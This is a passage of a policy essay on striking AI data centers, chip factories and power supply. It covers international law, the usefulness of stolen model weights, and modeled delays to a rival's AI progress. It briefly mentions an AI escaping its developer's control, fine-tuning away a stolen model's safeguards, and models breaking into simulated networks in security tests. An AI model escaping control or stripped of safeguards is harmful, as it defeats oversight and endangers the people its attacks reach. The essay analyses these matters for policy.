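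**A rival whose AI is escaping its control.** Necessity is easiest to show in this case, but Article 51 is hard to apply because no state is attacking. The rival government could cut the power itself or consent to a foreign strike, and its consent would remove the legal problem. If it refused to do either, the attacker might argue, as the United States did for its 2014 strikes on the Islamic State in Syria, that a state may act in self-defense on another's territory if the government there is unwilling or unable to stop a threat. Many states reject this argument, and the attacker would still have to show that the AI was about to cause harm comparable to an armed attack.

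An agreement on AI safety could give states a clearer reason to act. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes a preemptive strike from the use of military threats to enforce well-defined safety standards that a country has violated. Basing a strike on such a violation would make it less arbitrary, but not necessarily legal. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so it could not by itself justify an attack on a state that hasn't joined.

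### When a data center is a lawful target

Once an armed conflict begins, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that this law applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. A state defending itself can therefore commit war crimes, and starting a war illegally does not change which targets a state may attack under this law.

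Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either test is civilian, and attacking it is illegal. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but the same definition applies to them as customary law.

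Whether a commercial data center makes an effective contribution to military action depends mainly on its current and planned use. According to Just Security, a center makes such a contribution if it stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI. A contract between its owner and the armed forces is not enough, because the contribution must come from the building itself. Past training of a model that soldiers now use elsewhere is not enough either.

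A preventive strike would therefore be hard to justify even under the law on targets. A campus training a general-purpose model for civilian customers is not a military objective just because a rival fears what the model might later do. The attacker would need good evidence that the armed forces were using the campus or would use it. Under the prevailing rule, an attacker in doubt must treat the campus as civilian.

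#### Dual use and civilian dependence

Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. Software may separate military from civilian data while both remain on the same physical equipment (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026, *In the Line of Fire*), so a missile cannot strike only the military data.

The law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to civilian servers in a building that the military also uses. The United States and Israel hold that it does not, because military use makes the whole building a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does, and that the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce the damage. A cyberattack on the military servers alone might be one such precaution.

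On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable injury, death and physical damage outside the building. This includes harm to patients if a hospital loses a critical service, but not customers being unable to open their banking apps. Outsiders often don't know which services a data center runs, so an attacker may struggle to estimate the harm. Backups also affect the military advantage weighed against that harm, because destroying one center achieves little if the rival's armed forces can quickly switch to another.

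#### What lawyers said about the 2026 strikes

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf were the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR. Iran said the sites supported its enemy's military and intelligence activities. *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), a Pakistani newspaper article, reports that Iran later called civilian-owned technology sites "functional extensions of adversarial power."

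In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) write that Iran's strikes on data centers were likely war crimes. They found no public evidence that armed forces were using the centers, and they argue that even military use might not have made the attacks lawful, because bombs cannot single out particular servers. They did not have enough information to judge the reported American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran, but thought those also risked being indiscriminate.

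Just Security concludes more cautiously that Iran broke the law if nobody was using the centers for military purposes or was almost certain to do so. If US forces were using them, the strikes could have been lawful under the American view of dual use. US rules generally keep the military's cloud data inside the United States or on American bases, which makes sensitive military use of the Gulf sites less likely. Iranian state television reported that the strikes' purpose was to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes.

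Others disagree about whether data centers can be lawful targets at all. SMEX, a Beirut digital rights group, argues that they should not be. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) accepts that those supporting military AI may qualify in some circumstances. This position is closer to existing law, which gives no blanket protection to any kind of commercial building, but it also exposes American companies. The Intercept (2026) points out that Amazon, Google and Meta all work with the Pentagon, so their server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories.

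Governments can reduce the danger to civilians by keeping military computing away from civilian services, and the law requires them to take such precautions where feasible. South Korea has a separate data center for its defense ministry, and Amazon makes self-contained modules that the US military can deploy on its own. Moffet and Travers compare putting military systems in a shared data center to building a munitions factory in a residential area. Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more credible by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack would then seem more likely to escalate. But doing so endangers those civilians and conflicts with the duty to protect them.

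## Whether destroying compute can deny a model already stolen

A state that steals a frontier model may gain the weights, the ability to run them at scale, and a head start on building a better model. Bombing its data centers can limit how many copies of the model run at once and slow the training of a successor, but it can't remove the weights. How much this hurts the state depends on what it wants the model for.

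### What the thief has

Model weights result from large investments in data, algorithms and compute, as RAND points out, and a thief gets them without paying for that work. But the weights are only a list of numbers until software arranges them into a working model. A contributor to *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, an online discussion, guessed that recreating this software from the weights alone could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how novel the design was. The same contributor thought thieves would probably take important parts of the code too. A capable intelligence service can therefore probably run a model it steals.

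Building a model better than the stolen one is harder because, as Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it. The stolen model could still help with the research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster, which a thief could use in its own projects.

A thief could also use the model for distillation, training a new model on the more capable model's answers. American companies' safeguards against distillation helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, a Chinese developer, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A thief running the stolen model on its own chips would not face those safeguards.

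### How many chips a stolen model needs

A hypothetical stolen model with one trillion parameters (weights), each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. That size is realistic, since The Business Times puts Z.AI's current model at 750 billion parameters and its delayed one at roughly 3 trillion.

To run the model, the chips must hold the weights in their memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and the data the model is working on. Eight older H100s have only 0.64 terabytes, so the thief would need two such servers. B300s rented for $7.19 an hour each in late November 2026, or about $500,000 a year for a server of eight.

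One server can handle many requests at once. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* measures AI output in "digital workers," each equal to what one person produces in an eight-hour day on tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, producing around 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. It then compared that output with the speed of human thought, and with the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people a known time.

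The estimate was about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. That is about 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent, but the true number could be less than one or more than 600.

If the stolen model needs as much compute to run as GPT-5 did, 10,000 digital workers would need about 700 H100-equivalents, or about 35 B300 servers. If they ran on H100s that used 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as in the largest 2025 system, they would draw about a megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building could supply.

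The same method gives a rough estimate of the size of other jobs. The ranges in the table come only from Epoch AI's interval, so they leave out other sources of error.

| Job | Amount of work | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model at all | One server of eight B300s | 20 |
| Research or analysis | 10,000 digital workers | 700 (20 to 12,000) |
| Breaking into networks | 1,000 attacks at once | 3,300 |
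| Automated AI research | 10,000 copies, each 100 times as fast as a person | 200,000 (5,000 to 3.6 million) |
| Developing a successor | OpenAI's research and training at the end of 2025 | 870,000 |

### Uses that need few copies

Cyberattacks need the fewest chips of any use with obvious military value. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests in which the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

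Fifty dollars would rent one B300 for about seven hours, so the run used the equivalent of one or two chips. A thousand such attacks at once would take about 1,300 B300s, or the 3,300 H100-equivalents in the table. That is far more compute per copy than Epoch AI's central estimate for a digital worker. A typical run cost more than the quickest one, but even several times as many chips would be a small part of one large campus.

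The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result is a better guide to what a thief could do than to what an ordinary customer could do. Someone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. The simulation had no security team fighting back, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so real networks would be harder to attack. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems often run for years on software with known flaws, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw the defenders missed.

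A strike on the largest data centers would do little against uses like these. The attacker would have to destroy nearly every cluster of a few hundred chips, because the thief could move the model to any surviving cluster by copying a file. For the same reason, a strike would do little to stop a small weapons program from getting expert advice from a model with its safeguards removed.

### Uses that need many copies

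At the other extreme, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times and working around the clock. The copies would match the output of 3 million people working eight-hour days. At Epoch AI's central rate, running them would take about 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the working compute of Huawei's Horinger campus.

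Developing a successor to the stolen model takes even more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading American developers each used between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI was at the top of that range and used about half its compute for research and training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Stealing the weights spares the thief the work of developing one model, but developing the next still requires those experiments.

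China's own compute at that date, including smuggled chips, was between 1 million and 2.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as one or two of the American developers used. A strike that destroyed half of it would seriously reduce the compute China could use to develop a successor. Other users would bear some of the loss, because the government could reassign their chips to that work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to work outside the frontier labs.

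Suppose a strike destroyed nine tenths of China's compute, and the government used all the rest to run the stolen model. It would still have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 1.5 million digital workers at Epoch AI's central rate.

That workforce shrinks if the model has to do more computation for each task, and developers increasingly improve results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that if a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its owner can run only one hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. The 1.5 million digital workers would become 15,000. Ord expects that a thief who wanted to use the model as widely as today's leading models are used would spend much more on inference than the theft saved on training.

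A strike does the most damage if future models need a lot of compute to run, but efficiency gains may let a company run just as many copies on the chips that survive. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of its compute, mostly on chips specialized for inference. If so, a company that lost nine tenths of its compute could still run all of them, provided enough of those chips survived.

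### Behind with the same model

The best argument that destroying compute matters after a theft is that a rival with the same model but less compute can still lose. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the capability of a country's AI and the number of chips it can run on. Delaney suggests that China's shortage of compute might keep it uncompetitive even with American models. If the United States has seven to nine times China's compute, it can run seven to nine times as many copies of the same model. Destroying half of China's compute would double that ratio.

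The ratio matters most in a long competition. Two countries using the same AI to develop weapons, run factories and design better AI would progress at different speeds, and the gap could grow as each new model helped build the next. It matters less when the rival needs only a certain amount of work. If 1,000 copies are enough to break into a power company, the attacker gains little from a thousand more, and a defender with many more copies is safer only if it uses them to find and fix the flaws in time.

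This argument also counts against bombing, because the United States already has the larger share of compute. If compute decides the contest, a rival that steals a model will stay well behind without a war. If it doesn't, destroying the rival's compute won't restore the lead. A strike makes most sense when the rival has enough chips to catch up but would not have enough after the attack.

### Compute in other countries

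A state that loses its data centers can rent others abroad, as Chinese companies already do. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, uses about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s.

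Tencent's chips alone would support about 550,000 digital workers at Epoch AI's central rate. INF Tech's chips are too few to train a frontier model, but Tan considers them enough to fine-tune one, or adjust it with further training. Fine-tuning could include removing a stolen model's safeguards.

To destroy these chips, the United States would have to bomb its ally Japan or countries with no part in the dispute. China would face an even bigger problem if it tried to punish an American theft this way, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and American companies have plenty more abroad.

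Rented chips are less dependable than a country's own. The provider can cut off a customer, and Tan notes that cloud companies are technically able to monitor what their customers run, though they generally say they don't. A spy agency would be reluctant to load a stolen model onto such a system. Chinese companies also cannot move private data out of the country, so they must customize models on local clients' data inside China, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

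The US government can restrict access to this compute, which is much safer than bombing it. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, describes the rule as stopping companies from using foreign data centers to get around chip restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance" for one data center or several linked ones. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license or risk losing future chip exports.

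The rule could slow the development of new models considerably. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its foreign compute, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. But an H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, enough for the 10,000 digital workers in the illustration. A thief could also divide the work between unconnected data centers and rent them through shell companies, which Tan lists among the ways to hide how much compute a customer uses.

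### Smaller sites, cheaper models and giving the weights away

A state that stole a model could spread its chips across many small buildings within its own borders. Ord points out that dispersal hampers inference much less than training, so a state expecting an attack could keep running the stolen model even if it had to stop training a successor.

A state that stole a model could also get more work from each surviving chip. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in AI Security Institute tests, GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, performed at a level similar to Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 on a simulated network attack. A test of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus. The difference suggests that a thief could distill a stolen model into a smaller one and run more copies, though prices include profit and other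 costs, so they are only a rough guide to the hardware needed.

If the thief expected to lose nearly all its chips, it could give or sell the weights to an ally. Banerjee thinks another state might pay over $100 million for them, but doubts the model would be worth that much if free models are only a few months behind. An ally with few chips couldn't run the model widely either, but it could still use it for cyberattacks, and bombing the original thief would not stop that.

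The thief could publish the weights. Banerjee considers this unlikely because revealing the theft would damage the thief's diplomatic relations. The developer might, for example, have trained the model to react to a secret phrase, which would let it recognize the model as its own. But a strike would already have made the theft public, and a government whose data centers had been struck would have less reason to protect its relations with the attacker. Publishing would still end any advantage the model gave the thief over third countries. It would also leave the attacker worse off than before the strike, because its best model would be available to every government and criminal group that could afford a server.

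### How a stolen model loses value

The developer usually keeps improving its models after a theft, but the thief can improve the stolen copy only with enough compute and skill. Ord estimates that, if developers keep training at the same scale, the value of stealing a model falls by about three-quarters each year, because better chips and algorithms make an equivalent model cheaper to train. A theft that saved the thief $1 billion in training costs would save about $500 million if it happened six months later and about $250 million if it happened a year later.

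Open-weight models also catch up. The AI Security Institute found that they trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. It warned that this did not show whether they would match the most recent jumps in capability. Such jumps can be large. GPT-6 Astra compromised a simulated network every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. A thief who copied a model just after a jump would have a model that no open-weight model could match for a while.

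A model can still do harm after newer models surpass it. An attacker can use a year-old model against a hospital that hasn't updated its software. The model's usefulness as a weapon declines as defenders fix the flaws it can find, which may happen much more slowly than the developer releases new models.

A strike would deny the thief the most soon after the theft, when the government considering it may not yet know that anything is missing. Each month of investigation reduces that benefit, while the danger of war stays about as high. The main exception is a model that speeds up AI research. At Banerjee's fivefold rate, a thief with enough chips could do a year's research in under three months, so waiting would give it time to develop a successor from the stolen copy. The reason to strike would then be to prevent the successor, and that reason would be much the same if the rival had developed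 the first model itself.

A strike could also make the stolen model useful for longer. If the rival retaliated against the developer's own data centers, as Hu Xijin wants China to do, the developer would have less compute to train better models.

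## How long destroying compute would delay a rival

A strike that leaves a rival's AI model intact may still delay the rival. The length of the delay depends on how fast the rival was adding chips before the attack, whether new chips keep arriving afterward, and how quickly its software is improving.

### The arithmetic of lost chips

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. It is only an illustration, because it ignores software progress entirely. Suppose a country's compute grows by a factor of g each year and a strike destroys a fraction f of it. The lag is how far the country has fallen behind its own schedule, so a country left with the compute it had two years earlier has a lag of two years. On the day of the strike,

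lag = log(1/(1 − f)) / log g.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so an annual growth factor of g = 3 is a reasonable starting point. If the strike destroys 90 percent of the rival's chips, the lag is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years.

It shrinks quickly if new chips keep arriving. A country with 100 units of compute would have planned to add 200 over the next year. The strike leaves it with 10, but the 200 still come, so after a year it has 210 units instead of 300. The lag is then

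log(g/(g − f)) / log g = log(300/210) / log 3,

or about four months. Destroying 99 percent of the original chips instead of 90 percent would barely help the attacker, since 200 of the country's 210 units arrived after the strike.

A strike delays the country much more if the attacker also cuts off 90 percent of new supply. The country then always has a tenth of the compute it planned to have, so the lag stays at 2.1 years. If the attacker cuts off supply but leaves the existing chips alone, the lag starts at zero and grows. The table shows all three cases for a country whose compute would otherwise triple every year.

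| Time since the strike | 90% of existing chips destroyed | 90% of new supply cut off | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | 25 months | None | 25 months |
| One year | 4 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| Two years | 1 month | 18 months | 25 months |
| Three years | Under 2 weeks | 22 months | 25 months |

The supply figures assume that the chip supply stays cut off throughout, which depends on how long the damaged factories take to repair. Even so, the table shows why the choice of target depends on timing. Bombing data centers causes the largest immediate setback, while cutting off chips takes a year or more to have much effect.

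### A model of strikes on the United States and China

A quantitative model published in July 2026 also accounts for software. It measures a country's progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

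Software could account for most of the growth. The model's author estimates that an AI that could easily match an expert virologist would need about ten billion times GPT-4's effective compute, or ten successive tenfold increases. More and better chips will probably supply no more than three of those increases by 2030. The rest would have to come from better algorithms, and bombing data centers would not destroy algorithms that researchers already know.

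The calculation has four steps:

1. The author sets a target, the effective compute needed to train a particular kind of AI. The targets include an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and superintelligence.
2. He projects how much physical compute the United States and China will have. Romeo Dean's forecast for AI 2027 supplies the growth of the world total, and Epoch AI's data supply each country's share and how it is spread across sites.
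3. A model from the AI Futures Project estimates how quickly algorithms improve. Progress depends partly on compute, because researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run the AI systems that help design them.
4. He removes the compute that a strike would destroy and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

The paper then varies the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip factories, whether the attacks continue, and whether the struck country gives its surviving chips to one project. It groups the attacks into minimal, medium and maximal strikes.

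#### Minimal strikes

A minimal strike hits either the largest data centers or the supply chain, but not both. The author finds that destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute has very little effect on when it reaches the target. Each year brings more new compute than the year before, so the country soon replaces most of what it lost.

Attacking the supply chain works far better if done early. Fewer than about a dozen plants worldwide make or package the most advanced AI chips, and the author thinks destroying them would probably eliminate more than 90 percent of future compute for years. At its peak, the delay is nearly ten times as long as the delay from bombing data centers. But it shrinks around when very powerful models begin to appear, because by then the rival already has most of the chips it needs.

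#### Medium strikes

A medium strike hits both data centers and the supply chain. Hitting the supply chain too adds little to the longest possible delay, but it keeps the attack effective if it is launched later. A country that has just lost most of its chips depends more on new ones, so losing the factories hurts it even if it was close to its target.

#### Maximal strikes

In a maximal strike, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the country's compute, then keeps destroying 90 percent of whatever comes online each month. The chip factories are also destroyed, so few new chips are made. If a tenth of the planned chips were made and a tenth of those survived, the country would add only 1 percent of the compute it had planned.

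Destroying nearly all of a rival's compute would delay it the longest, because extra compute has diminishing returns for research, so the last chips a country loses matter more than the first. But the attacker would have to keep bombing for as long as it wanted the delay to last. That would mean a long air war rather than a single raid, and it would make peace harder to negotiate.

#### The results

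Extensive attacks on compute delay the target by roughly one to five years. In the scenarios, attacks in the last year before superintelligence never delayed the target by more than three years. The paper concludes that destroying compute cannot permanently stop a determined country, because it can build new data centers, experiment on its remaining chips, and keep using every algorithm it has already discovered.

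A single raid on data centers would probably delay a rival by months, which matches the simple arithmetic. The longer delays in the range of one to five years must come mainly from losing factories or from continued bombing, since the supply-chain attack has a peak nearly ten times as high.

Even the shorter delays require a large operation. One conservative count is several dozen targets across data centers and the supply chain, and one target can contain several buildings that the attacker would have to hit separately. Bombing only two or three sites, which a government might hope to present as a limited action before offering talks, would delay the rival very little.

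China would find it harder than the United States to delay its rival by destroying compute. The United States has a much larger share of world compute, so China would need to hit significantly more targets. China also relies on Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled, that come from the same Taiwanese plants as America's, so destroying those plants would badly damage its own supply. The United States could hardly bomb the plants to deprive China of chips, so it would have to rely on export controls to restrict China's supply.

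### Pooling the chips that survive

After a strike, a government could give the country's surviving chips to its best AI developer. Most of those chips would have been serving ordinary customers or running smaller companies' projects. In the July 2026 model, the leading company gets 90 percent of the surviving compute and 90 percent of all the compute the country builds later. The company uses all of this compute for AI research and stops serving customers, who had been using 37 percent of its most advanced compute.

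If the attacked country responds by concentrating its compute in the leading company, it nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. After an attack on the supply chain alone, that company can even have more compute than it would have had in peacetime. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could frighten the US government into concentrating the country's compute, which would help the project China wanted to slow.

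A strike that destroyed 90 percent of American compute could still leave OpenAI with more chips for research than it had before, if it received most of the surviving chips. By rough figures for the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. If the United States had about 72 percent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, it had some 11 million. The strike would leave about 1.1 million, and nine tenths of that is roughly 970,000.

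The number overstates how useful those chips would be, because they would be of different types and scattered across smaller sites, which suits experiments better than a single large training run. The rest of the economy would also lose nearly all its AI services, and the calculation leaves out that loss.

If a strike destroys a fraction f of a country's compute, pooling what survives makes up the leading project's whole loss only if its research previously used less than 0.9 × (1 − f) of the country's compute. For a strike that destroys 90 percent, the limit is 9 percent. A developer that already had half the country's chips would still be far worse off after pooling.

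A country can also pool its compute only once. The author expects the fears that might prompt a strike to lead governments to take control of AI projects, so a government might have pooled its compute before it was attacked. In *AI 2027*, China has already begun pooling its compute when the United States considers attacking. If the compute was already pooled, a strike would cause a longer delay than the estimate that assumes pooling after the strike, because the government would have no civilian chips left to reassign.

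### Why an early strike delays most

Early in a race to superintelligence, the rival has fewer large sites, and most of the chips it will need do not exist yet. An attacker can stop those chips from being made by destroying a few factories. In the table above, cutting off supply three years ahead delays the rival by 22 months, while doing so one year ahead delays it by 10. In the final months, the rival already has the chips, so the attacker must strike many more data centers for a shorter delay.

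An early strike would delay a rival the most, but the evidence to justify it would be weakest then. Three years before superintelligence, a government would have little evidence beyond forecasts, which disagree by years. It would have to start a war over a model that nobody had built, based on assumptions that its own experts probably disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that leaders will dismiss superintelligence for lack of evidence. If so, they are least likely to order a strike when it would be most effective.

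The red line that Hendrycks has proposed would come late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes his example of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research." He expects the path from there to superintelligence to take months, and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it. A government that waited for this signal would have much better evidence, but it would be striking in the final year, when the July 2026 model gives a delay of at most three years and damage to factories would have little time to matter.

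The value of a delay also depends on what the attacker can do with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how the United States and China could jointly restrain AI development, assumes a follower six months behind the leader. It estimates that the follower would need 12 months to catch up even if the leader stopped completely, because there would be less and less to copy. By that estimate, a Chinese strike that halted American progress for nine months would leave China slightly behind, even without damage from American retaliation.

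The time a strike gains may also be less useful for safety research than its length suggests. According to the paper presenting the July 2026 model, a bombed country would probably move its best projects into hardened buildings under military control. It would then have stronger reasons to build AI that could defeat the attacker and weaker reasons to cooperate on AI safety. An agreed pause of the same length would give both countries time for safety work without creating those incentives.

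### Whether construction would continue

The July 2026 model assumes that the struck country pays whatever it takes to keep to its original construction schedule. Its author acknowledges that investors and insurers might refuse to risk billions of dollars on buildings that an enemy has shown it will bomb. If they refused, the delay would be longer.

By simple arithmetic, if a country lost 90 percent of its compute and then added only half the new chips it had planned, its lag after a year would be 11 months instead of four.

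An attack would give investors, who were already nervous in late 2026, another reason to leave. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) describe a November market crash that erased about $3 trillion in value. They blame doubts that AI would earn enough to justify its cost, and cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

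A government could pay to rebuild the data centers. Rebuilding 90 percent of American AI compute as it stood in January 2026 would have cost roughly $300 billion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. The US government could borrow that much, and a country that had just been attacked over its AI program might consider the program worth paying for.

Even with more money, a struck country could not rebuild its data centers much faster than it first built them. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports that shortages of equipment and labor and slow permits were already holding up data centers. A government could waive the permits in an emergency, but it couldn't quickly produce more transformers or electricians. The manufacturing limits that CNAS describes would also prevent a sudden increase in the supply of chips. The July 2026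 model therefore probably understates the delay on this point.

### Whether compute keeps growing so fast

The faster the world makes chips, the sooner a country can replace those it has lost. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, estimates that compute grew 3.4-fold a year in the past and grows about 2.2-fold a year now, and projects that growth will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. It attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

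If compute grew 2.2-fold a year, a country that lost 90 percent of its compute would have a lag of eight months one year after the attack, twice as long as if compute tripled each year. At 1.25-fold growth, the lag at that point would be almost six years, and the country would need nearly three years to regain the compute it had before the attack. The same strike would therefore delay a country far longer in a mature, slow-growing industry than during a boom.

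The supply of AI compute was still growing rapidly in 2026. Epoch AI (2026) found that the compute in Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100-equivalents. In three months, one company shipped almost as much compute as two campuses the size of Colossus 2 contain. How much a strike could achieve depends heavily on whether this growth slows before or after superintelligence.

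### How fast software improves

Faster software progress generally shortens the delay. The delay is most uncertain for the period after AI completely takes over AI research, when a rival would also be most tempted to strike.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow by about six orders of magnitude in the first year of that period if the company goes as fast as it can. Destroying 90 percent of the company's chips would reduce its effective compute by one order of magnitude, which it would recover in about two months at that pace.

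That is too optimistic for the company, because research also slows when fewer chips are available for experiments and for running the AI researchers themselves. Suppose the strike halved the pace to three orders of magnitude a year. The company would then need to gain seven orders of magnitude, the original six plus the one it lost, which would take 28 months instead of 12. The delay would be 16 months, mostly because of slower research. The length of the delay therefore depends mainly on how much research slows when compute falls by nine tenths, which nobody has measured for a company whose researchers are mostly AI.

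Forecasters have also changed their minds about when this period will begin. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier models did, largely because the project now assumes that AI will speed up research less before then. If superintelligence arrives later, an attack on chip supply has more time to take effect. If AI speeds up research sooner than the project now expects, there is less time, and the attacked country recovers more quickly from its losses.

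*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the combination of better algorithms, better chips and methods for training across many sites will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without large data centers. Sabotage could then slow the most advanced projects for a while, but it could not hold AI at a fixed level. To keep a rival below some threshold, an attacker would have to find and destroy smaller and smaller sites each year.

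### How much compute China has, and how much it needs

The July 2026 model puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 14 percent and lowers it to 9 percent by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and rented chips. The 14 percent figure comes from two estimates published by the newsletter ChinaTalk. Aqib Zakaria counted chips from every source and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Nick Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, worked backward from what Chinese companies use AI for and got 2.8 million. Corvino describes his method as the less precise of the two, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

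Based on Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, China's share of the world's compute may already be near 9 percent. If compute triples every year, a country with 14 percent is only about five months ahead of one with 9 percent. The lag after a strike depends on the fraction of chips destroyed, so in the simple arithmetic, losing the same fraction would delay both countries equally.

The delay depends more on where the chips are. Zakaria's count includes Chinese companies' estimated use of Western cloud services. If a third of China's compute were abroad, destroying 90 percent of what was at home would leave China with 40 percent of its total. The lag on the day of the strike would be 10 months instead of 25.

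The US government could reduce China's remote access to chips without a strike. As late as May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that Washington had not used its authority over chip exports to restrict this access, and that it had few tools for data centers on American soil. The November rule on foreign data centers closes part of the gap, which supports the July 2026 model's assumption that China's access will shrink. In a war, American companies would presumably cut off their Chinese customers. A strike would delay China longer if its remote access were more tightly restricted.

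Chinese developers may need less compute than their American rivals to stay close behind them. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three, even as the United States tightened its export controls. Other estimates put the gap at six to nine months, so it may have shrunk less, but China has still stayed much closer than its share of the world's compute, perhaps a tenth, would suggest.

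Copying is one reason the July 2026 model could overstate the delay for China. The model estimates how long a country takes to reach a target with its own compute, but China can also learn from American developers as long as they keep advancing and their methods keep leaking. In the calibration used by *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. At that share, a strike that ended all of China's original research would at first remove only about a fifth of its progress, provided that China kept enough chips to use what it learned.

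## Data centers, power supply or chip factories as targets

An attacker can reduce a rival's compute by destroying its data centers, the equipment that powers them, or the factories that make their chips. In the July 2026 model, attacking the factories causes the longest delay, provided the attack comes early. But most of the important factories are in Taiwan, and a power grid serves many people who have nothing to do with AI. The choice of target therefore affects how long the damage lasts, who else suffers, and what kind of war the victim thinks has begun.

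### How many sites matter

Vogt and Kollars count more than 10,000 data centers worldwide in their Modern War Institute article, but a small number of sites hold a large share of the AI chips. Thirteen large American sites had about 15 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database have 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The United States has about 72 percent, so even if every site were American, together they would have only about 60 percent of the American total. Although the database may lack some large sites, an attacker trying to destroy 90 percent, as in the July 2026 model, would probably have to hit many smaller ones too. A single site can also include buildings several kilometers apart, because Epoch AI's *Data Centers* generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one site if they share an owner or operator.

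Public counts are much less useful for China. Only three of the 86 sites are Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) puts the number of large and very large data centers in China at 633 in 2023. Most of them probably run ordinary servers, and an attacker would need to know which ones are used for AI.

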